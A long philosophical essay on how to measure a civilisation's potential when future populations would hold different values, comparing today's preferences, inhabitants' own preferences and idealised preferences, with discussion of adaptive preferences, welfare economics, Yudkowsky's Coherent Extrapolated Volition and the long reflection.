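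These objections are decisive if C's 10 is meant to measure how well C's people live, but they have less force if it measures how much reason people today have to aim for C. A defender of the fixed version can admit that C's people have excellent lives by their own standards and still not want to bring C about. But anyone who says that C's people are "missing out" is again making a claim about their well-being, and today's preferences are poor evidence for that.

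Rabinowicz also reports the philosopher Sven Danielsson's objection that if the rainforest would stay valuable whatever people preferred, it is hard to see how its value depends on preferences. Rabinowicz answers by stating explicitly that value is relative to a point of view. Relative to our preferences, the forest is valuable in every possible world, including worlds where nobody wants it. Relative to different preferences, different things would be valuable in every possible world.

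This preserves the dependence on preferences, but C's people can do the same with their own preferences. Relative to those, C is the best future in every world, including ours. The comparison with the metre fails here because people today and C's people disagree about what the civilisation should have done, and no conversion will settle that disagreement. People with a longer metre don't disagree with us about the umbrella, since we can convert their measurements into ours.

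### England in 1700

Suppose a council of English landowners in 1700 had applied the fixed version, scoring England's possible futures by its own preferences. Danaher writes in *Axiological Futurism* that for a very long time most societies held that slaves and women were morally inferior to adult men who owned property. That changed only over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Hopster (2022) adds in *Future value change* that birth outside marriage was a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and now arguably has no moral significance there, while chastity has lost much of its importance across the Western world since the 1960s.

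The council would have liked some things about modern England, such as the harvests and the number of children who survive. But it would presumably have preferred the same wealth with its own social order intact. Judged by that preference, much of what modern people consider moral progress was a failure to fulfil England's potential.

The council also couldn't have scored some of the things we care about. Hopster points out that people clearly articulated sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and that privacy changed from a physical notion into one about information. He expects the challenges of coming decades to prompt new moral responses too. So the 70 that people today give the settled galaxy may be wrong because they misjudge the weight of things they already value, or because they can't account for values that nobody has thought of yet.

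A defender of the fixed version can reply that "today" means our time, so the council's scores don't count. That is consistent, but the council could have dismissed our scores the same way. A more promising reply is that we know better than the council did about slavery and can explain why. But then our preferences have authority because of the reasons behind them, and somebody in 2300 may have better reasons.

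But a weakness of this example is that we are judging the change after it has formed us. C's people could likewise imagine that we had imposed our horror of designed contentment on everyone after us, and feel the same relief that we feel about the council. People in any self-endorsing future will be glad that their ancestors didn't bind them, so their relief is not evidence that the change was an improvement. Danaher makes the related point that even if moral truth is timeless, people's grasp of it varies, and a change may take them closer to it or further away.

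Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, set out eight ways of responding to the prospect that morality will change again, without endorsing any of them. They find that the right response depends on how certain we are about the coming changes. If people today had good grounds to think that their descendants would all be vegetarians, and for sound reasons, they could now revise the scores they give possible futures. But if they know only that some of their attitudes won't last, they can't tell which scores to change and can only trust all of them a little less.

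### Locking values in

Some people think that later values should have at least as much authority as ours, and that we should avoid fixing them in advance. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) considers arguments for and against shaping our descendants' values. Ending racism will take generations, so it seems reasonable to make our descendants less inclined to it, perhaps one day by editing genes. But we would need to be extremely confident in our attitudes before closing off radical change, and Rini asks whether anyone would dare to settle the ethics of forms of media that won't exist for another century. The people who control the techniques for shaping values are also likely to benefit from existing power structures. Future people will see what she calls our "thumbprint on their moral scale", and may rightly resent it even though they can't escape it.

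Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, considers the same problem for a small group that might one day control very powerful AI. He thinks it would be a tragedy if any modern society locked in its current values, and asks readers who doubt this to imagine the Romans doing so 2,000 years ago. He wants the future to be "great on its own terms", and proposes that the group first end the immediate danger of destruction, then pass the larger decisions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth.

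A commenter objected to Soares that there is no neutral process for deciding how values should develop. People's values can develop in many ways, most procedures for letting them develop are bad, and choosing a good one requires using our own preferences about how values ought to change. The commenter didn't think this was a disaster, only that Soares shouldn't describe the result as free of our fingerprints. Another commenter defended Soares, saying that the present is good on its own terms, not the Romans', because the Romans couldn't lock in their values. The first commenter replied that the present has no terms of its own and that it is good on his terms.

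The reader seems right about this, but choosing a procedure still leaves much more open than choosing an outcome. Suppose that people today give C a 10 if its founders impose it, but would give it a 40 if their descendants reached it through centuries of free argument. C is then two futures, and the top row needs a separate score for each. People with these preferences have a reason to protect free argument, even at some risk of ending up with 40 when they could have had 70. They would still be applying today's standard, so one can oppose locking in today's values without giving up that standard. One has to give it up only if one thinks that later values should count even if people today, all things considered, would rather they didn't.

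### Drift without improvement

Soares's case relies on moral progress. *Predicting Future Morality*, a forum post, reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that changing circumstances explain the moral shifts of the last few hundred years better than improved moral reasoning does. One example in the post is the sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill. If Hanson is right, values in 2300 will suit the conditions of 2300, and we have no reason to defer to them just because they are later.

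Hanson now thinks the process has gone wrong altogether. His interview in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* is headed "Humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". By cultural drift he means, roughly, that norms keep changing although the pressures that used to weed out harmful ones have weakened. Today's preferences are a product of the same drift, so his worry is not an argument for holding on to them. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he sees his own culture as broken and "can't stay loyal" to it, including its key norms. He also doesn't treat every change in values as a loss. In the title of his review of a book on the dangers of AI, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he mocks the assumption that successors with different values must be worthless.

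A contributor to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* uses the Romans to argue the opposite side from Soares, saying that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. Another replies that this judgement doesn't come from outside the culture, because valuing what a culture preserves is part of belonging to it. Soares and the first contributor can both be right, since a Roman who judged the future by his own preferences had good reason to lock in Roman values, even though people now have good reason to be glad that he couldn't.

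## Judging each future by the people who would live in it

Under the inhabitants' standard, Romans judge only Rome and modern people judge only the modern world. We compare the two by asking how much the Romans favoured Roman life and how much we favour ours. The equivalent scores for the three futures are on the diagonal of the score table, where each future is rated by the people who would live in it. The society designed for contentment (C), which people today rank last, comes first with 95, well ahead of the settled galaxy (B) with 65 and the quiet Earth (A) with 60.

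### The diagonal rule

Bykvist proposes this rule for individual lives. One life is better for a person than another if she would favour it more while living it than she would favour the other while living that one. A life she would favour is also better than one she would be neutral about, which is better than one she would disfavour. In his career example, the philosopher would rate Sweden 8 if she lived there and Oxford 0 if she lived there, so Sweden is better for her. The rule also gives an answer for the man who will regret either choice. He would rate marriage −2 as a husband and bachelorhood 6 as a bachelor, so he is better off single, even though he will then wish he were married.

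Bykvist arrives at the rule largely by criticising its rivals. One rival is to read down the columns and count every possible self's score for every life. He objects that if a woman would love a life while leading it, and would have no regrets, it is hard to see why it should count against that life that she would have hated it had she led a different one. A third self, who leads neither of two lives, could also reverse their ranking even when the two selves who do lead them agree. In the score table, the three future peoples give B an average of about 32 because A's people and C's people dislike it, though nobody who lives in B does.

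We could instead read along the rows and mark a life down for what the person misses by leading it. In the score table nobody wishes for a different future, so regret changes nothing. But if we subtracted the good each people sees in the futures it missed, A would fall from 60 to 10, because its people see some good in both alternatives (20 and 30). C would fall only from 95 to 65, because its people see little good anywhere else. This method would therefore penalise a society for being broad-minded. Bykvist replies that missing something good is not in itself bad. Regret can make a life worse, but a person's attitude to her life as a whole already includes how she feels about living with that regret.

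The diagonal rule ranks the options in the same order whichever of them comes about, so an assembly can find the best one without first predicting its own choice. It also doesn't give anybody's life a low score because people with different values disapprove of it.

The rule also changes what counts as a loss. At the original chances (30% for A, 50% for B, 20% for C), the expected value is now 69.5, and the policy that people today think best lowers it to 67.5. A and B each score more than 60% of what C does, so none of the three futures loses most of the civilisation's potential. This will often happen, because people who approve of their own world give it a decent score almost whatever it is like, and even a tyranny could score quite well if it taught its subjects to love it.

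### What the choosers want to become

The diagonal leaves out the top row, so the calculation no longer includes people today. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes a struggling artist, Paul, who could go to business school, acquire a banker's preferences and succeed in finance. On a scale from 0 to 1, Paul gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. As a banker, he would give the banker's life 1. The diagonal rule compares 0.8 with 1, so by that rule business school would improve his life.

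Paul disagrees, because he cares about which preferences he has as well as about satisfying them. Voorhoeve calls these wider preferences "extended" and thinks they matter a great deal, since part of being committed to a cause or a friend is wanting to stay committed. Someone who ranked his possible future values only by how easily he could satisfy them would have no real commitments. Yet on the diagonal rule, whatever helps Paul keep his love of art is worth less to him than whatever would turn him into a contented banker.

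Voorhoeve doesn't think that Paul's present preferences should take priority either. If Paul becomes a banker through a process that he doesn't regret and that wasn't coerced, it would be odd to keep calling him badly off by an artist's standards. Averaging his preferences over time doesn't help much. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, the average might imply that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good, even if he now saw no value in them.

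The people choosing a civilisation's future are in Paul's position, except that they will be dead by the time C's people are enjoying themselves. Being dead by then weakens their claim only if the scores are meant to measure how well lives go. Parents who hope their descendants will still care about freedom are not hoping for anything for themselves.

### Sour grapes

C's 95 is also suspicious because of how C's people came to give it. In *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, Jon Elster uses the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are too green to eat. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, yet if his preferences settle what is good for him, he loses nothing by going without. Such preferences are called adaptive, and Elster asks why wants should be the test of a social choice when a process that "preempts the choice"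 may have shaped them.

His question fits C even better than it fits the fox. The fox adjusted to a vine that was already too high, whereas C's founders chose both the society and the temperament that would approve of it, so the approval of C's people is a product of the decision it is supposed to justify.

The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Whatever we did would then satisfy them, so we could no longer use a rule of satisfying preferences to decide what to do. On the diagonal, every future would get the same high score. In the example, people in A and B have not fully adapted, so they presumably still have complaints, which lower the scores of those futures. A civilisation might therefore find it easier to fulfil its potential by changing what its people want than by improving their world.

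### Striking out manipulated preferences

The natural reply is to count only preferences people formed without manipulation, as Bykvist does in his grid. If C's preferences fail this test, C drops out and B ranks first, with 65 to A's 60.

People adjust their wants to their circumstances all the time, often wisely, so it is not obvious what the test should be. A dancer with a ruined knee might deliberately cultivate an interest in choreography. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. But the difference between her and the fox can't just be that she changes her wants consciously. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that most people don't consciously cultivate their desire for food or sleep, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy.

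Colburn also considers whether the preferences we endorse on reflection are the trustworthy ones. He takes a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman about a wife brought up to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of this disobedient wish. If endorsement were the test, her wish to obey would be the authentic one, though it is the one her upbringing instilled. C's founders could easily pass such a test just by making people who are content and also glad to be the contented sort.

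Elster leaves autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever remains once we have removed the desires that bad mechanisms produced. Colburn objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which mechanisms are bad. He proposes that a preference lacks independence when its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, the audience may want some and think it is because ice cream is nice. The real explanation works only while they don't know about it. If they find out, they either drop the desire, keep it for some other reason or come to see it as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on sincerely explaining his dislike of the grapes by their sourness if he knew that he had invented the sourness.

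Whether C's preferences pass this test depends on what C's people know. If the founders hid what they did, and people would stop being content if they found out, the preferences fail. If every child in C learns at school exactly how the founders redesigned human temperament, and is delighted with the result, the preferences pass because nothing is hidden. Colburn offers freedom from hidden influence only as a necessary condition for independence, so this open version of C might still fail some further test. I suspect most people who find C horrible would find the open version nearly as bad.

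A stricter test could exclude both versions of C, for instance by rejecting any preference that somebody deliberately instilled to suit a plan. But it would also reject the preferences of B's people if their schools raise children to love the frontier, and values that nearly everyone learned from their parents. A's preferences could fail even Colburn's test if its people, like the fox, call expansion vandalism only because it is out of reach, their ancestors having scrapped the rockets.

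To choose between these tests, we need some view of what is wrong with manipulation. Colburn appeals to an ideal of autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. C's people may not care about deciding for themselves, and nothing in the inhabitants' standard requires them to. Voorhoeve likewise discounts preferences that respond to an "unduly limiting environment", which requires a judgement about which limits are undue. These may be good ideals, but they don't come from the inhabitants' preferences, which were supposed to settle the matter.

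Excluding C's preferences also leaves C with no score, rather than a low one. B then wins because its only serious competitor has been disqualified. We can no longer use the testimony of C's people to judge whether they live well.

### Whether 95 is more than 65

Even if we have no reason to doubt any preference on the diagonal, the ranking depends on comparing numbers from different rows. If we halve all the scores that C's people give, 20, 10 and 95 become 10, 5 and 47.5. The proportions within their row stay the same, and they would still accept the same gambles. But C now has 47.5 on the diagonal, so B wins with 65. If we also reduce the scores that B's people give by a tenth, B falls to 58.5 and A wins.

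So we need a common scale, which the gambles don't supply. Voorhoeve gets his 0.8 and 0.3 from a method that does. For each set of preferences, he gives 1 to the best possible combination of circumstances and preferences and 0 to the worst. Every other combination gets the probability of the best at which the person would be indifferent between having that combination for certain and gambling between the best and the worst. Paul's 0.8 means he would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of succeeding as an artist and a 20% chance of struggling as an artist with a banker's tastes.

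If the score table contained every possibility, this method would produce a three-way tie. Extinction would score 0 in each row and each people's own future would score 1, because each people likes its own future best. The tie breaks only if some people can imagine something better than what they have. If the ambitious settlers of B can describe a future to which they would give 130, their own future scores only 0.5, while C's still scores 1 because its people can't think of any improvement. The method therefore favours civilisations whose people can't imagine much better than what they have.

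Bykvist responds to doubts about comparability by arguing that we constantly compare the strength of different people's attitudes. People say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, and others understand them, even if they disagree about what makes it true. He adds that we can define favouring something as preferring it to something one is indifferent about. Comparing how much two selves favour their lives then means comparing the strength of two preferences. Theorists who work only with preferences need such comparisons too, or they will have little to say about cases where possible selves disagree.

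That reply works against his opponents in the debate about single lives, but it doesn't tell us how to compare Jane with someone whose emotions an engineer has redesigned. We judge how much Jane loves John from what she says, does and gives up, and we assume she is built roughly as we are. That assumption fails for C's people. Bykvist notes that without a common scale we could still rank lives people favour above lives they disfavour. That would count against a future whose inhabitants hated it, but if we take extinction as the neutral point, A, B and C are all favoured, so we can't rank them against one another.

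### Comparing populations without measuring feelings

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by leaving out strength of feeling. *Universal Social Orderings* (Fleurbaey and Tadenuma, 2009) ranks combinations of an allocation (who has which goods) and a preference profile (how each person ranks bundles of goods). Such a ranking can compare two countries, or one country at two times a century apart, even if the people in each want different things. It can also rank any two such combinations, unlike an earlier criterion of Amartya Sen's, which gave no ranking when each of two populations considered itself better off than the other.

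Fleurbaey and Tadenuma start with three conditions on how to judge an individual's situation. First, if someone's preferences stay the same, she is better off with a bundle she prefers. Second, to compare situations, we need to know only which other bundles each person would find exactly as good as the one she has. Third, tiny changes in a bundle must not cause jumps in the evaluation.

Three more conditions concern whole populations:

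- If two people have the same preferences and one has more of every good, a transfer that narrows the gap without reversing it does not make things worse.
- A person whose goods and preferences are the same in both states makes no difference to their ranking, so we can leave her out.
- Copying a whole population, goods and preferences included, makes things neither better nor worse.

Fleurbaey and Tadenuma prove that, given the first three conditions, only one family of rankings satisfies the other three, and it gives absolute priority to the worst off, even though none of these conditions looks extreme. To rank two states, we compare the worst-off person in each and prefer the state where that person is better off. If they tie, we compare the next worst off, and so on. If the populations differ in size, we first copy each population until the two are the same size.

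The main step of the proof compares two states with equally many people, where the worst-off person in the first is better off than the worst-off person in the second. We start from the second state and raise everyone except its worst-off person above anybody in the first state, which is an improvement. Then we lower those people, one at a time, to the level of the first state's worst-off person, and each time we give the second state's worst-off person a small gain that still leaves her below that level. The conditions imply that each of these steps is also an improvement, however large the loss and however small the gain, because they give us no measure of strength for weighing one against the other. At the end, nobody is above the level of the first state's worst-off person, and one person is below it. The first state is better still, so it must be better than the original second state.

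This priority is not the only option. The published version of *Universal Social Orderings* (Fleurbaey and Tadenuma, 2014) also provides foundations for rankings that add up individual scores. The condition about copying is optional too, and it matters for a choice between a small population on Earth and an enormous one in the galaxy. We can replace it with the condition that there is always some possible person whose addition would leave the value of a state unchanged. In the resulting rankings, extra people count in favour of a state if their well-being is above a certain level, and against it if their well-being is below that level. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma leave the level for others to set.

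### Forests and voyages

We still need a way to say who is worse off when people want different things. One method, which Fleurbaey and Tadenuma take from earlier work, is to find how many reference bundles each person would consider exactly as good as what she has. Another is to find the least money that would buy her an equally good bundle at fixed reference prices.

Suppose there are two goods, hectares of forest and voyages into space. A's people value one hectare as much as three voyages, and B's people value one voyage as much as three hectares. Each population has two members.

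| Person | Has | In bundles of 1 hectare and 1 voyage | In bundles of 3 hectares and 1 voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of A's two people | 5 hectares, 1 voyage | 4 | 1.6 |
| B's first person | 2 hectares, 6 voyages | 5 | 3.3 |
| B's second person | 3 hectares, 3 voyages | 3 | 2 |

With the first reference bundle, both populations average 4, but B's worst-off person has only 3, so A is the better state. With the second bundle, which contains more forest, B's worst-off person has 2 and A's people have only 1.6, so B is better, even though nobody's goods or preferences have changed. A's people look poorer with the second bundle because they love forest, so fewer of those bundles match what they have.

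The choice of reference bundle therefore plays much the same role as the choice of scale for C's people, but it is easier to debate. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma show that using a given bundle amounts to accepting one more principle of fairness, that transfers from richer to poorer are never bad when everybody holds goods in the proportions of that bundle, whatever their preferences. People can debate whether those proportions are right without knowing what goes on in anyone's mind.

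Even the principle that someone with more of every good is better off, which we might hope to use instead of a reference bundle, conflicts with respecting people's preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) explain why in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*. In the example, one of B's people with 6 hectares of forest and 2 voyages has more of both goods than one of A's people with 5 and 1. But A's person would be just as happy with 1 hectare and 13 voyages, and B's person would be just as happy with no forest and 4 voyages. In that comparison A's person has more of both, so the principle implies that each is better off than the other.

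The model doesn't remove the worry about adaptation either. A person's 2 hectares and 6 voyages are worth 5 of the first reference bundles if she has B's preferences, but only 3 if she has A's. A government that cut down the forests could raise her score by teaching her not to miss them.

The model's largest omission, for a definition of potential, is that preferences cover only a person's own bundle of goods. A's people think it wrong to settle other planets even if they never have to go there, and the model can't represent this. It also can't represent a wish that humanity should govern itself, that a species should survive or that one's grandchildren should share one's values. The people in the score table judge whole courses of history, and many of their reasons are of this kind.

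### When goods, people and preferences are all uncertain

People today don't know which people will exist in the future, what those people will have, or what they will want. In *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) study this combination of uncertainties, which arises in climate policy, among other areas. They find that no ranking of social prospects can meet even minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for the preferences people have before the uncertainty is resolved.

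Their 2020 paper proves a closely related result for a single person, prompted by the question of whether future generations will care about nature or get used to a damaged environment. The proof relies on three principles. If one prospect turns out better than another in every possible case, it is the better prospect. If a person's preferences are fixed, we should respect her choices between gambles. And when nothing is uncertain, her attitude to gambles does not affect how well off she is.

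Two people might rank all certain outcomes in the same way, though one is more cautious about gambles. If both face the same gamble, they end up equally well off however it turns out, because caution is irrelevant once the outcome is known. They must therefore be equally well off with the gamble itself. The same is true of any other gamble, so caution can never affect how well off they are. But one of them may be indifferent between two gambles while the other prefers one of them, and we were supposed to respect both people's preferences.

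The 2025 paper sets out three ways to avoid the wider result, and the 2020 paper helps to show the drawbacks of each. One is to stop deferring to people's own attitudes to risk. For each possible outcome, the evaluator finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then applies a utility function of their choosing to those levels and takes the expected value. This keeps the evaluation fair and consistent, but it may give a high score to a gamble that cautious people would dread.

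Another escape is to stop requiring that society's ranking take the form of an expected utility. The evaluator replaces each person's gamble with the certain outcome that she would find equally good. Fleurbaey and Zuber give the example of an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, which a cautious person might value at 22,500 for certain. Someone indifferent to risk would value an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000 at 23,000, so he counts as better off even though he will be poorer whichever outcome occurs. A government could then justify an expensive education programme that made everyone bolder but poorer. The supposed improvement again comes from changing the people, and Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this escape the least appealing of the three in the single-person case.

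The remaining option is to let attitudes to gambles affect comparisons between people even when nothing is uncertain. A cautious person who has been lucky may then count as worse off than a bold person with the same income, just for being cautious. The score table already works this way, because its numbers come from gambles and the diagonal compares them as though each future were certain to happen. Fleurbaey and Zuber make such comparisons by rescaling each person's utilities, multiplying them by a positive number and adding a second number, but people's choices between gambles don't determine which numbers to use. For C's people, a multiplier of one gives 95 and a multiplier of a half gives 47.5.

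## Judging by the values people would hold after reflection

The four groups of judges give different scores, but some of them may be mistaken. Suppose A's people give the settled galaxy (B) only 20 because they believe that settlers would wipe out native life on thousands of planets. If they learned that those planets were lifeless, they might raise B to 70 and agree with people today. If every disagreement between the groups were like this, better information and longer thought would lead them all to the same scores, and nobody would need to compare C's 95 with B's 65.

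Philosophers use "idealised preferences" to mean the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had reflected longer. If everyone's idealised preferences agreed, the civilisation's potential would have a single standard. We use the top row to judge futures by today's standard and the diagonal to judge them by their inhabitants' standard. If all the rows were identical, the top row and the diagonal would contain the same numbers, so we would not have to choose between the two rules. As van Roojen saw, it would also no longer matter whether merely possible people should count.

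Much moral disagreement seems to come from different beliefs about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. It is uncertain how much disagreement would remain after people had corrected all such mistakes.

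### A perfectly informed adviser

Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want for her. This adviser is the same person, but with all the relevant facts (including what each possible life would be like to live) and with her errors of reasoning corrected. Her advice is for the ordinary person, who still lacks that knowledge, so she can recommend a library even if she has no use for one herself.

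Bykvist doubts that such advisers would agree. In his example of the philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden, her Oxford self could know everything about the life of a folk fiddler and still not want it, because what she wants also depends on her character. To make her possible selves agree, idealising would have to cancel the effects of even the most drastic changes in personality and belief, which he calls "a tall order". Telling each self how her attitudes would change helps only with things she wants on condition that she will go on wanting them, and her ideals don't depend on that condition.

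We could make the selves agree by defining an ideal preference as that of an adviser who knows what is truly worth wanting and cares about nothing else. All the possible selves would then give the same advice, but their preferences would be what Bykvist calls an "idle wheel". They would agree because they were all reporting the same facts about value, so we could consult those facts directly, if there are any. If Oxford and Sweden are equally worthwhile, an adviser who cares only about worth will be indifferent between them, so the philosopher's own taste can't break the tie.

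C's people are a hard case for the version that corrects only facts and logic. They can know all about the galaxy, make no mistakes and still prefer their own society, because its founders changed their temperament as well as their information. We might try to avoid both of Bykvist's outcomes by giving the adviser admirable traits as well as knowledge. Many of C's people will presumably not qualify if she must be independent-minded, but they will do better than anyone else if she must be calm. To choose between these traits, we need a view about which kinds of character make good judges, and that is much of what B's people and C's people disagree about.

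### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to idealise the preferences of all humanity together. He was asking what goal to give an extremely powerful AI, and he didn't want its programmers to write their own morality into it. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

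To extrapolate the volition of a person, say Fred, we predict what he would want after several changes. He would know more and think faster, much like an ideal adviser. He would also be more like the person he wishes he were. If he has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the murder isn't part of his volition. He would also have "grown up farther together" with everybody else, because people form many of their views by talking to one another. The procedure then acts on the wishes that people's extrapolated volitions share. Those wishes can also change the procedure itself, if people would want it to ignore certain desires or would want a different procedure.

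Yudkowsky's measure of this agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so he suggests that a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

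He distinguishes several ways a volition can be hard to extrapolate. One is muddle, or self-contradiction. An example is Bykvist's man, who will regret whichever he does, marry or stay single. Another is spread, which means that the volition might end up in any of several places and nobody can predict which. He also describes distance, which is greater the harder it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

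The score table has little muddle and a great deal of spread. Depending on how it happened, growing up farther together might lead people today to A's views, B's or C's, and each set of views would be stable once they had reached it. In such cases, Yudkowsky advises leaving the options open until people have actually decided, and having the machine stop without doing harm if spread and muddle are too great. That is sensible advice for building a machine, but it doesn't give us a standard of potential for civilisations whose possible futures hold different values.

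The procedure also starts from people alive today, so the people of A, B and C count only as people we might become. Yudkowsky knows that the result may shock us, as modern England would have shocked the council of 1700, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off, with no other powers. If the outcome were C, the judge would have to decide whether her horror meant that the extrapolation had gone wrong or only that she didn't yet understand the result.

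Agreement might also be reached in ways that few of us would accept. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The score table would then have fewer rows only because the majority had removed some.

He didn't expect everyone to arrive at the same theory of what matters, and he wrote that his procedure would have no moral authority. He offered it as a first step, from which humanity could choose something better. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he allows for more than one reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together, so that she no longer feels a need to adjust them. He describes the task as superposing the species' "possible reflective equilibria" and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them.

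### Perhaps a million years

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill would have people do the reflecting themselves. *What is existential security* sets out Ord's plan, in which humanity would first make the risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low, then spend a long time working out which future is best, and only then try to achieve its potential. The entry *Long reflection* collects suggestions for how long the middle stage should last, which range from centuries to perhaps a million years. More recently, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. A viatopia is a society that is on track for a near-best future, although its members don't yet know what that future would be.

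When people actually reflect, nobody has to predict what they would conclude, and they can reject arguments that don't persuade them. But reflection also changes the people who do it. A civilisation that delays expansion for 10,000 years while it debates on a safe Earth would be living a life rather like A's. Its people might come to like that life, and supporters of expansion could reasonably complain that the delay had influenced the verdict.

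On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised a different worry with MacAskill. If moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, another thousand years of change might leave us with worse values. MacAskill replied that it isn't a random walk in general, because the best arguments are among the influences on people's beliefs, though unfortunately a weak one.

A weak force could keep people's values close together if it pulled them towards a particular point, but not if it pushed them all in the same direction. Imagine people's values as walkers on a plain who set out from the same spot, each taking one step per generation in a random direction. After 10,000 generations, the group has scattered, and a typical walker is about 100 steps from the start. A steady wind from the west would carry everybody east without bringing them any closer together. But if the walkers also moved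 1% of the way towards a particular landmark in each generation, a typical walker would eventually stay within roughly seven steps of it, however long the walk lasted.

So good arguments could lead people to agree even if each argument had only a slight effect, provided that they moved everyone towards the same values. If C's people and B's people respond to different arguments, each group will move towards different values, and longer reflection will only make each more settled in its own.

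### What people already agree on

People with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy. Opinion has also turned against slavery and in favour of democracy, so much so that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. The World Values Survey, conducted in many countries over several decades, provides further evidence of a common trend. Forethought reports that people in industrialising societies generally shift from traditional to secular-rational values. As economies move on to services and knowledge, people shift from survival values, which put security first, towards self-expression values.

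The fact that people's values have been moving in the same direction isn't enough to show that they will converge. Two countries can both move towards self-expression and stay as far apart as they were. The survey also covers attitudes to matters such as religion, family and politics, not choices between whole futures. And people who care more about self-expression may well find more varied things to express.

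Forethought argues that the agreement on health and wealth is also shallow, because these are means to many different ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases, and they could work together for centuries. But once people are healthy and rich, the first will want to redesign lives for maximum pleasure, perhaps ending in uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything. The second will see almost no value in such lives. B's founders and C's founders could likewise have voted for the same hospitals.

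Some agreement also comes from pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it didn't begin with reflection. East and West Germans also grew more alike, but nobody suggests they did so by working through the arguments about redistribution.

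People have also not reflected very much so far, so any closeness between their views now is little evidence of where more reflection would lead them. Two walkers who set out from the same place will be close together after ten metres, even if they are heading in different directions. Forethought adds that advanced technology could also let people change their own natures as they reflected. Some might stay human, some might enhance their bodies, and others might become software and modify themselves in many different ways.

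The liberal trend of the last few centuries may have been an accident. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War. Alternatively, liberal values may suit economies like ours, and might lose that advantage once machines do all the work. Or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming. We can't rerun history to test these conjectures, or to test the optimistic view that the trend came from better moral reasoning. The trend therefore gives only weak support to the hope that everyone would agree in the end.

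How much progress there has been also depends on the values used to judge it. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total amount of wellbeing, could regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Farms that did not exist in their present form in 1900 now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, a step backwards according to many moral views.

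Past moral improvements often came about because victims of injustice protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, nor can people who never come to exist, and somebody could design digital minds that enjoy being servants. Similarly, if something is wrong with the contentment of C's people, they are unlikely to complain about it.

### Two utilitarians with one theory

People might still come to agree after very long reflection, since present disagreement doesn't prove that they would disagree for ever. Forethought doubts this mainly because they would have to agree on so many questions. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, wanting the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it and what sort of brain or computer produces those experiences most efficiently. Many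 of the candidates will be experiences that nobody has ever had. People who value other things as well would also have to agree on how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and whether a galaxy twice as full of good lives is twice as good.

This argument is strongest if no single set of answers is correct. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's preferences, people who reflect could converge on them, though Forethought warns that people might not care about what they discovered.

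People without moral facts to rely on also have a good reply, which is that they may not need to agree so exactly. The two utilitarians have to settle every detail only if a small mistake about pleasure would waste most of what a future could be worth. Forethought thinks it might, especially for a civilisation powerful enough to fill the galaxy with one carefully chosen experience. But someone who thinks value comes from a rich mixture of things, with diminishing returns to each, can treat the same mistake as minor. Rough agreement might be enough to rank three futures as different as A, B and C.

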